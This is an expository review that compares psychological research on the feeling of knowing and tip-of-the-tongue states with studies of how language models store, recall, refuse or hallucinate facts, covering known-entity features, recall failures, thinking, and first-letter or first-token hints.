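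Koriat measured partial information directly by using material that people could recall in countable pieces. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, which kept them from rehearsing, and then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong, so they had reason to leave out letters they doubted. Finally, they rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100 and tried to pick it out of eight options.

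The feeling rose with the number of letters reported, from an average of 18 for no letters to 40 for two and 88 for four. When the number of correct letters was held fixed, reporting more wrong letters went with a stronger feeling in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials, a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the average rating was 90. In both cases the student had remembered the string from the previous trial, which was the answer to a different question.

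The feeling still predicts recognition even though wrong letters count this much towards it. Koriat explains this by arguing that memory mostly produces correct fragments. In this experiment 89% of the reported letters were correct, so the number of letters a person reported, right or wrong, was a good guide to whether they would recognise the string. The gamma correlation with recognition (0 is chance) was 0.58 for this count and 0.55 for the students' own ratings. Since the ratings predicted recognition no better than the count, there is no need to suppose that people had any further access to memory.

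Koriat does allow that people have some indirect information about accuracy, because correct fragments tend to come to mind faster and ease of recall also strengthens the feeling of knowing. Later findings conflict on how much accuracy matters, according to Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*. They reversed Koriat's order by asking 26 people to report their feeling of knowing before any fragments, and they counted more kinds of partial knowledge. People with more accurate fragments were more likely to recognise the answer.

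### Questions that attract wrong answers

If the feeling of knowing is accurate only because most fragments are right, it should fail on questions that bring mostly wrong information to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, collected such questions. In the first experiment, 36 students tried to answer 95 general-knowledge questions and predicted whether they would recognise each answer. Koriat then sorted the questions by the answers students gave. Six students answered the question about Bob Dylan's original family name, all correctly (Zimmerman). Fourteen answered the question about the first Roman emperor, but none gave the correct answer, Augustus.

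The feeling predicted recognition well for the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers (gamma = 0.69), but not for the 37 that drew mostly wrong ones (gamma = −0.05). When students had a strong feeling about one of these misleading questions, they put their chance of recognising the answer at 94% on average, but they recognised only 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Even students who had left the question blank, rather than writing a wrong answer, were overconfident when they had a strong feeling, predicting 92% and recognising 36%.

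In a second experiment, 30 other students had five seconds to make a judgment about each question and then chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Koriat matched the first two groups of questions in the table on how many answers they had received in the first experiment. The figures exclude the few cases in which a student wrote an answer during the five seconds.

| Type of question | Average predicted recognition | Actual recognition |
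|---|---|---|
| Attracts mostly right answers | 76% | 73% |
| Attracts mostly wrong answers | 76% | 44% |
| Attracts few answers of any kind | 59% | 45% |

Students felt equally sure about the first two types, although they did far better on one than the other. Within the misleading questions, the relation between feeling and recognition reversed, so the more strongly students felt they knew an answer, the less likely they were to choose it (gamma = −0.18).

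Koriat deliberately sought misleading questions, and the wrong option in the test was usually the most common wrong answer, so these figures overstate how often the feeling fails in ordinary life. In the first experiment, students who gave an answer also had a stronger feeling when it was right (95%) than when it was wrong (84%), so some direct detection remains possible. Koriat attributes the difference to right answers coming to mind more easily. That is plausible, but this experiment did not measure how easily answers came to mind.

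### How familiarity and access combine

The two surviving accounts are compatible, and Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined them. They first asked Israeli participants which US state contains Yale University. Nobody gave the right answer, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising it at 45% on average, but recognised it only 8% of the time. When another group was asked about the College of William and Mary, nobody offered an answer and people correctly felt that they didn't know. Both groups knew the same list of states. Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that candidate answers strengthen the feeling of knowing only after a familiar name has prompted people to search for them.

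They tested this with sets of four questions. Each set paired a familiar or an unfamiliar subject with a category that brings many or few names to mind:

- Who composed the music for the ballet *Swan Lake*? (familiar subject, many composers)
- Who was the choreographer of *Swan Lake*? (familiar subject, few choreographers)
- Who composed the music for *The Legend of Joseph*? (unfamiliar subject, many composers)
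- Who was the choreographer of *The Legend of Joseph*? (unfamiliar subject, few choreographers)

Forty students each answered half of the 72 questions and predicted their chance of choosing the right answer from four options. Average predictions were 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They were also higher for large categories (45%) than for small ones (38%), and this difference was much larger when the subject was familiar. A careful reasoner might expect the opposite, because a larger category offers more ways to be wrong.

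Students had recalled slightly more correct answers to some types of question than to others, so direct detection might still have explained the pattern. The researchers therefore looked separately at the eight sets in which nobody recalled a correct answer, and found the same result. Recognition across all the questions was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Familiarity and candidates both matter, but the order in which they act remains uncertain. The theory predicts that familiarity acts first and candidates matter only later, so category size should have little effect on an immediate judgment. But in a second experiment, students who judged right after reading the question, at about 2.2 seconds, said "yes" to 48% of the questions about large categories and 35% of those about small ones. Students who waited ten seconds showed the expected combined pattern more clearly, but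 the difference between the groups' patterns was not statistically significant.

Most researchers now accept some version of these two accounts. Pournaghdali and colleagues list partial retrieval, familiarity with the question, or both as the prominent theories. So someone can sincerely report a strong feeling of knowing when they only recognize a well-known name and recall several wrong candidates. The feeling is good evidence that someone knows the answer only where familiarity and partial retrieval usually accompany correct knowledge.

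### Features that mark a name as known

A language model could make the same mistake if it used a name's familiarity to decide whether to answer. Researchers can look for a familiarity signal in the model's hidden activations. A single number in these activations rarely has a clear meaning, so they search for *features*, which are patterns across many numbers that become active for a particular kind of content. They can find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few patterns from a list of thousands.

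Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method mainly on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace.
2. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got none right. They dropped the names in between.
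3. They recorded which features were active as the model processed the last token of each name.
4. They kept the features that separated known from unknown names across all four categories.

Some features were active mostly for known names and others mostly for unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a city or a song. To test whether the model used these features, the researchers strengthened them one at a time while the chat version answered questions. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model refuse questions about known names, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

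The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model already distinguished known names from unknown ones after pretraining, and that fine-tuning connected this distinction to refusing.

### The default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. They built a simplified copy of the model out of features, used it to map which features strengthen or weaken which others, and then checked the map by changing features in the model itself. They compared a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The model answered "basketball" to the first and said it couldn't identify Batkin. The map suggests the following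 sequence:

1. The format of a user's question to an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. Refusal is therefore the default.
2. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, which allows the model to give an answer.
4. Separate features supply the content of the answer, in this case basketball.
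5. An unfamiliar name leaves the "can't answer" features active, so the model refuses.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. The change removed the refusal but did not supply a true answer to replace it.

The same thing can happen without interference when a person is famous but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and told it what to reply if it was unsure. It named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors and a name less familiar to the model, it said it didn't know.

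Karpathy's name probably activated the known-entity features, which suppressed the refusal before the model had found a paper that he wrote. The model still had to produce a title, and the one it gave fits what it had probably learned about him, since Karpathy did work on the ImageNet project. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features, the model became more likely to say that it didn't know. Much as with the question about Yale, a familiar name led the model to answer, and it used related but wrong information. The model might also have believed, wrongly, that Karpathy wrote the paper, in which case its stored knowledge would be at fault as well as the refusal mechanism.

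### How far the parallel goes

The two studies support each other because they found similar features with different methods in models from different developers. But both used models from 2024, and neither establishes that newer models work the same way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their detailed account of refusal is based on a few examples, while Ferrando and colleagues tested many names but traced less of the mechanism.

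Later work supports the view that such signals reflect familiarity more than truth. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers based on real associations with the subject of the question, as the answer about Karpathy seems to have been, with wrong answers that had little connection to it. The unconnected errors left a distinct trace in the hidden activations, but the errors based on real associations went through the same internal steps as correct answers and looked much like them. This conflicts with more optimistic results from classifiers trained to predict whether an answer will be right, perhaps partly because the studies include different kinds of errors.

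Known-entity features correspond best to question familiarity. They respond to the name before the model has produced any answer, and they influence whether it attempts one. But a feeling of knowing is also a judgment that a person can report and that a recognition test can check. Neither study of these features tested whether a more active "known" feature means that the model is more likely to recognise the right answer among alternatives. The model only answered or refused, so the studies also did not show that it can report the state of these features in words.

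People with a strong feeling of knowing can also keep searching and say that the answer hasn't come, which these models rarely did. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiarity seems to have switched off the refusal, and the model then produced whatever fitted best. Ferrando and colleagues dropped every name that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, so their study left out the cases in which a model knows a little about someone, where partial recall is most likely.

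## Facts a model stores but fails to recall

A model that learned a fact but cannot retrieve it may have partial recall to report, while one that never learned it can only report "I don't know". The model's answer alone does not reveal which is the case, because it may give the same wrong answer in both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two cases apart.

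One example is a question about which band made its debut at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may have learned nothing about the gig, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played and fail only because the question starts from the club instead of the band.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in pretraining. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on. There are two tests of this, and passing either is enough:

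1. The model sees the text of the article up to the point where the answer appears ("the Boardwalk") and has to continue it.
2. The model sees the same text, but a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence.

A fact counts as *known* only if the model can answer four questions about it without the article. Two direct questions, worded differently, name the band and ask for the club, and two reversed questions name the club and ask for the band. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

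The researchers asked each model the four questions with and without *thinking*, which means writing intermediate text before the final answer. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out a fact it had not stored. Combining the results gives five profiles. The table shows how often each occurred in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of late 2025, and in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model.

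| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

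The full study covered 2,150 facts and 13 models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34% of them. Even with thinking, they missed 11–12%. So most of the facts these models got wrong were ones they could reproduce when given the article.

Model size mainly affected storage. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

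### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were most common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but without thinking it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Researchers had usually assumed that models got rare facts wrong because they hadn't stored them, which still seems right for small models but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

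Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. Earlier researchers named this weakness the *reversal curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

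They conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Their result doesn't quite establish this, because a link from band to club would be enough once "Oasis" is among the options. A model can start from Oasis, retrieve the Boardwalk and match it to the question. Either way, the model can recognise an answer that it can't produce, which is what Hart's recognition test measures in people.

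### How far the definitions create the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. This rule would produce a gap even if the article didn't help the model. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests would count as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴). That gap of 33 percentage points is about as large as GPT-5's.

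Real test results are not independent in this way. A model will often get two wordings of the same question both right or both wrong, and eight answers per question even out much of the randomness. GPT-5's scores allow a better estimate. Without thinking, it knew about 65% of the facts it had encoded and failed on the other 35%, or on 17% if we count only the direct questions. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from also requiring the reversed questions. The 17% still slightly overstates lost access, because it compares passing either of two tests with passing both of two others.

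Other design choices matter less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that kept the article's phrasing and questions in natural language. When they raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, the best models still encoded nearly all the facts and failed to recall many. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a similarly generous test of knowledge, counting a fact as accessible if the model answers correctly under any tested condition.

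A more serious doubt is whether the article lets a model work out an answer it never stored. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Before the model has to name him, the article gives the band's city, its founding year and the names of the three other founders. Those details might narrow the possible answers considerably.

To guard against this, the researchers kept the answer out of the text and had a language model discard answers that were easy to guess. Gemma 3 1B saw the same articles and passed for only 14% of the facts, so the text evidently doesn't give most answers away to a model that has stored little, although a larger model could infer more from it. A cleaner check would use facts that became public after training, since a model could reproduce those only by inference. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes research on model knowledge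 more broadly for rarely checking what a model saw in training. A smaller hint would also give less away, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes experiments that supply only the first token of the answer.

I think the figures are good evidence that large models often fail to recall facts they have stored, but I would treat them as an upper estimate of how often this happens.

 Both problems, the lopsided rule and the helpful context, push that estimate in the same direction.

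The study also provides little evidence about what a model could report when recall fails. The graders had a label for answers that are right but less detailed, such as "the Black Panther Party" when the answer was Fred Hampton, one of its leaders. These answers were rare, partly because the prompt called for only a short answer, and Calderon and colleagues left them out of the scores. A recall failure shows that a fact is *available*, in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense that some hint can bring it out, but not that the model has usable information when it gets the question without a hint.

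### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such information without giving the model an article. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it had not come up. They then scored every candidate answer in several ways, including:

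- the probability that the model would write it
- the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether it was correct
- the output of a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations

One study defines knowledge of a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question.

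One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles a BMW engine's. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two right candidates and four wrong ones form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The writing probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the "True" probabilities in five, and the classifier in all eight.

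On average across the three models, the classifier measured 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is the strongest evidence that a model can hold information it almost never expresses, but the classifier can rank an answer first without being confident in it. In the Volvo example it gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465, which means it still rated that answer as more likely wrong than right. Some right answers will also rank first by luck when there are few other candidates. The researchers also had to supply the right answer before the classifier could rank it, so the result concerns whether the model can recognise an answer, not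 whether it can produce one.

The classifier may not always be necessary. On logic tasks, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the supposedly hidden signal was in the model's output probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than using its probability of writing that answer. These models could therefore identify some correct answers that they were unlikely to give.

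### Wrong answers while the right one is still probable

Sometimes a model assigns the right answer a substantial probability but still gives a wrong one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one case the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and "Saint", "St" and other openings had a combined probability of about 0.5. But each was less probable than "Mos", at 0.31, so a model that always picks the most probable token would begin with "Mos".

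When nine fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models answered incorrectly, they assigned the right answer's opening tokens a combined probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of cases. The share rose with model size. Yeom and colleagues infer that larger models more often give wrong answers about facts they have stored.

Most of these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. In about 80% of them, the model picked a token that fits the right answer but then continued incorrectly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model had linked the question to Adam Smith. The stricter cases, in which the model picked a token that fits no form of the right answer, make up only 3% to 10% of wrong answers. Even in those cases, an opening such as "Saint" could belong to many other names.

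Fine-tuning does have an effect in the stricter cases. In the Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest fine-tuned model to 0.57 in the largest, while it stayed near 0.3 in the versions that were only pretrained. Fine-tuning seems to make large models put more probability on their answers, whether right or wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) also documents models giving wrong answers with high certainty despite having the relevant knowledge.

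A model can also recall the necessary facts and fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that require choosing between two candidates, and asked separately for the relevant fact about each candidate. In 61% of its errors on the choice questions, one Claude configuration answered both fact questions correctly. Calling these errors recall failures would be misleading, because the model produced each fact when asked for it.

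### How thinking helps recall

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often keep searching until the word comes, and thinking seems to do something similar for models. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall without thinking, but only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking helped more where recall without it was weaker. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones.

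When models trained to think did so, they gave the right answer in more of their eight attempts, which suggests that thinking did not help merely by making answers more varied, so that a right one occasionally turned up. Gemma 3 models, which thought only because they were prompted to, became less consistent. Thinking rarely recovered facts that were not encoded, which is some evidence that it does not work by letting a model infer the answer from other facts. This evidence is not decisive, because a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it.

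To test what thinking contributes, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than with no thinking, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra text apparently gives the model more computation before it has to answer. More filler helped only up to a point, and it never matched the full benefit of real thinking over repeated attempts.

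The content of the thinking also matters. With thinking turned off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When it was allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model the facts it had recalled, except for the statement that identified the tenth king, and it answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

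Recalled facts can also mislead. When every fact in the model's thinking was correct, the final answer was right 41% of the time on one set of questions and 71% on the other, compared with 26% and 32% when at least one fact was false. Hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the answers, but false facts went with fewer right answers even among attempts at the same question. Koriat found a related problem in people, whose feeling of knowing an answer grows as they recall fragments of it, whether the fragments are right or wrong.

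### Training and access to stored facts

Models do not automatically think in the way that best helps recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can teach them to think in ways that help more. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to improve recall in models that answer without thinking first. They rewarded models for right answers and tested them on facts that did not appear in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on one benchmark.

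Since the training did not teach the tested facts, the models must already have had some information about them. Yang and colleagues checked this by sampling 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions that a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the samples, but only 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. Before training, the models could usually reach the same answers within 256 attempts, so training had mostly turned right answers from rare guesses into first choices. However, the reward gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so it creates the incentive to bluff that Kalai and colleagues describe.

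Training can also make stored facts harder to recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a specialist field cut its score on general trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. The benchmarks cover different facts from the trivia questions, so this comparison alone can't show that the model still recognised the answers it no longer gave.

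In all these studies, researchers identified recall failures using information the model doesn't have when a user asks a question, such as the right answer, the source article or the results of hundreds of further attempts. Calderon and colleagues point out that even deciding when to think requires a model to detect that direct recall is not enough. In the leading models they tested, 10–20% of facts were accessible only through thinking, so a model that could detect its own recall failures could search longer when that was worthwhile.

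## Hints that release a missing answer

The source articles that Calderon and colleagues gave their models may have helped the models work out some of the answers. Psychologists give people in a tip-of-the-tongue state a much smaller hint, the first letter or sound of the word. One letter reveals so little that if a model then produces a word it has repeatedly failed to name, most of the answer must have come from the model itself. Two research groups tried this with language models in late 2026, one using dictionary definitions and the other trivia questions.

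### Naming words from definitions

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted Brown and McNeill's experiment with definitions of rare words. They gave 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, to six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers left out proper names and any definition that contained part of its answer. The largest Qwen model then reworded the definitions so that the models could not simply match a dictionary entry from their training text. It also listed every word that should count as correct and judged whether each definition fitted only one word.

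For each word, the models did six tasks, mostly in separate conversations:

- **Production:** name the word.
- **Feeling of knowing:** before trying, rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that they could pick the word out of four options.
- **Recognition:** pick the word out of four options.
- **Partial information:** after giving a wrong answer and hearing that it is wrong, guess the word's first letter or length.
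- **Self-report:** give the word, reply "TOT" if they know it but can't retrieve it, or reply "DK" if they don't know it.
- **Definition:** define the word when shown it.

Because a model's answer can vary between attempts, Xia and colleagues counted a word as a failure only if no acceptable answer appeared in 21 attempts. In one attempt the model picked the most probable token at each step, and in the other 20 it sampled. This rule still counts some words as failures that the model could produce with more attempts. A word that comes up in 10% of samples will be missing from all 20 about 12% of the time.

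The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, which the researchers had chosen to be harder. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but the right answer is "unilateralism". When given four options, it picked "unilateralism" every time, whatever their order. When the researchers told it that the word began with *u*, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 samples. It never did so in 20 new samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

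### How much recognition proves

That example is unusually clear, but models recognised most of the words they failed to name. They had to pick the right word from a list that also included a word with a similar spelling, a word with a related meaning and a random word of similar length and frequency. Each model saw the options in four different orders and passed if it chose correctly at least three times. The models passed for 89% of the English failures and 78% of the Chinese ones. If their choices had been unrelated to the right answer, they would have passed for about 24%.

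People did much worse on a similar test in Norman and colleagues' study, recognising only about 34% of the general-knowledge answers they had failed to recall, when guessing would get 25%. But the questions were different, and a definition probably reveals more about its answer than a trivia question does. A model could reject three words that don't fit the definition and choose the fourth without having linked that word to the definition before.

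Xia and colleagues measured this by replacing the right word with a *decoy*, a real word that nearly fit the definition. Models consistently chose the decoy in 28–41% of cases. When the right word was back among the options, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Inference from the definition therefore explains some of the recognition, but probably not all of it.

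Stricter tests also reduced the number of recognised words. With the original options, recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. With harder options, the ratios fell to 5.7 and 3.2. For four of the models, the researchers also required a correct definition, which lowered the ratios to 3.9 and 1.7. When they treated every doubtful case as unrecognised, recognised words still outnumbered unrecognised ones in English (1.7 to 1) but not in Chinese (0.65 to 1).

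### What one letter adds

Because multiple-choice tests have this weakness, Xia and colleagues rely mainly on the hint, which requires the model to produce the word. The hint is the first letter of an English word or the first character of a Chinese one.

To measure the effect of the hint, the researchers first needed to know how often a second try would succeed without one. A word that appears in 5% of samples has a 36% chance of not appearing in the first 20, but a 64% chance of appearing in the next 20. They therefore repeated the original question 20 times without a hint, which they call a *matched retry*. The table shows how often the models produced a word they had previously failed to name.

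| Second try | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint (matched retry) | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

A correct letter hint raised production by about 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese, and it helped every model in both languages. A wrong letter did worse than no hint, so the models evidently used the letter to choose their answers, whether or not it was right.

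A letter could also show which of several suitable words the researchers wanted, but ambiguous definitions can't explain the hint's effect. Three human annotators found that only 330 of the 640 English definitions clearly fitted a single word, so the automatic check had been too lenient. Yet the hint raised production by 50.5 points for those 330 definitions and by 50.1 points for the other 310.

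Whether a model recognised a word among four options poorly predicted whether a hint would help it produce the word. Given the correct letter, models produced 63% of the English words they had recognised and 49% of those they had not. In Chinese, the figures were 36% and 25%. Failing to recognise a word is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable information about it.

The models produced some missing words without a hint when the researchers told them to reason step by step and list a few candidates. Within five attempts, this recovered about 35% of the English failures, compared with 4% for five ordinary retries. In Chinese, it recovered only 7%, compared with 1.5%. The instruction contains no information about the answer, so the models must already have had what they needed to produce those words.

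### First-token cueing

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Jaewon Sok and colleagues tested hints on factual questions. They began the model's reply with the first token of the right answer (for "Saint Basil's Cathedral", this might be "Saint") and let the model continue, always picking the most probable next token. They call this *first-token cueing*.

The experiments covered 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and used three sets of English questions. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer.

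Giving the first token of the answer as a hint corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. The share was at least 40% for 13 of the 16 models and lower for the three least accurate. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of them. The hint also made some right answers wrong, but for every model it corrected more than three answers for each one it made wrong.

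Several controls show that the content of the token matters:

- A random token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average.
- A plausible but wrong token, chosen from the model's own likely openings, lowered it by 7–15 points in two Llama models.
- A generic opening equivalent to "my answer is" made almost no difference in the one model tested.

The hint also helped in all seven languages tested, but least in Arabic and Russian. The first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, which narrows the possibilities less than a whole syllable does.

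The hint worked best when the model already ranked the right first token highly. It corrected 66% of errors when that token ranked second to fifth, but only 30% when it ranked below the thousandth. So although some of these corrections select among answers the model already found likely, others recover an answer whose first token had very low probability.

Sok and colleagues conclude that many factual errors are failures to *start* an answer that the model could complete. This seems to conflict with Yeom and colleagues' counts, which imply that 12–37% of wrong answers begin with a token that fits an accepted answer. In Sok and colleagues' data, only about 7% of errors already began with the right token.

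Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. Yeom and colleagues accept the opening of any alternative form of the answer, and they mark replies by matching text, which can reject a correct answer that is worded unusually. Sok and colleagues accept only the first token of the main form and use another language model to mark replies. In both studies, first-token cueing can't help with an answer that starts correctly and goes wrong later, because the hint repeats a token the model had already produced.

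### Swapping the hints

A first token also gives away information about the answer. Sok and colleagues use the example of the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics. Someone who doesn't know the answer but learns that it starts with *P* may guess Paris, because few host cities start with that letter. Correcting an earlier wrong answer this way would show that the person can use a clue, not that they remember the fact.

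The researchers designed a *crossed-cue control* to separate these explanations. It works in four steps:

1. They choose questions for which the right first token is not among the openings the model considers likely.
2. They pair questions that ask for the same type of answer, such as a place or a person.
3. They give each question its own first token on one run and its partner's on another. The partner's token can't begin a right answer.
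4. They compare how confidently the model continues after each token, measured by how strongly it favours particular next tokens.

Every token is the right hint for one question and the wrong hint for another. This cancels out the effect of tokens that always have a predictable continuation. The researchers also focused on cases in which the model had initially given neither token more than about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

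In the four models tested, both the right and the wrong hint token usually changed the answer, and the wrong one did so slightly more often. So a changed answer doesn't show that the model recognised the hint as correct. But the models continued more confidently from the right token than from the wrong one on 60–67% of questions, where chance is 50%. Keeping the more confident continuation gave between about a third and two-thirds of the improvement that the right hint gave.

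This is evidence that models respond to more than the type of answer and the token's initial probability. The effect is modest, though: on at least a third of the questions, the model was equally or more confident after the wrong token.

Llama 3.1 8B often recognised a good first character but could not reliably choose one itself. The researchers had it answer each question 36 times, starting with a different letter or digit each time, and used its own probabilities to choose among the answers. The 36 answers included a right one for 64% of questions, but this method chose a right one for only 52%, compared with 50% for ordinary answering. When the model's original first character was wrong, it was more confident after the right character than after most of the alternatives in 83% of cases, but more confident than after its original character in only 40%.

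If a model can finish a word after someone supplies the first letter, *u*, that doesn't show it could have reported partial recall by saying, without help, that the word begins with *u*.

### Retrieval or constrained search

Even if a model uses its own knowledge after a hint, it could reach the answer by retrieval or by search. Someone solving a crossword may see a first letter and suddenly remember the word, because the letter helped them retrieve an answer they already linked to the clue. Or they may run through words beginning with that letter until one fits the clue. The letter then narrows the search, and they may never have connected the word with that clue before.

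Xia and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the same kind of hint for other words. When they supplied the first letter of an invented word, four models produced that word in none of 1,600 English trials and in one of 1,596 Chinese trials. This rules out very little, because the prompt asked for a real word, and a search through real words would also never arrive at an invented one.

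The decoys are more informative. Given a decoy's first letter, models produced the decoy for 14–21% of English items and 11–29% of Chinese ones. Given the right answer's first letter for the same items, they produced the right answer 53–73% of the time in English and 20–46% in Chinese. Part of that difference arises because several words could count as the right answer but only one as the decoy. When both were marked equally strictly, the right answer still came up more often than the decoy, by a factor of between 2.0 and 2.9 for English items and between 1.6 and 2.0 for Chinese ones.

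Either account would explain this result, since decoys fit the definitions less well than the right answers do. The researchers therefore looked at cases in which the decoy and the right answer fitted about equally well. In English, the hint released 62% of the right answers and 33% of the decoys, a difference that a search for any word that fits would not explain. But this comparison covers only 44 definitions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the rates were almost the same, at 32% and 31%. The right answers may also differ from the decoys in other ways, such as how often they appear near the definition's words in training text.

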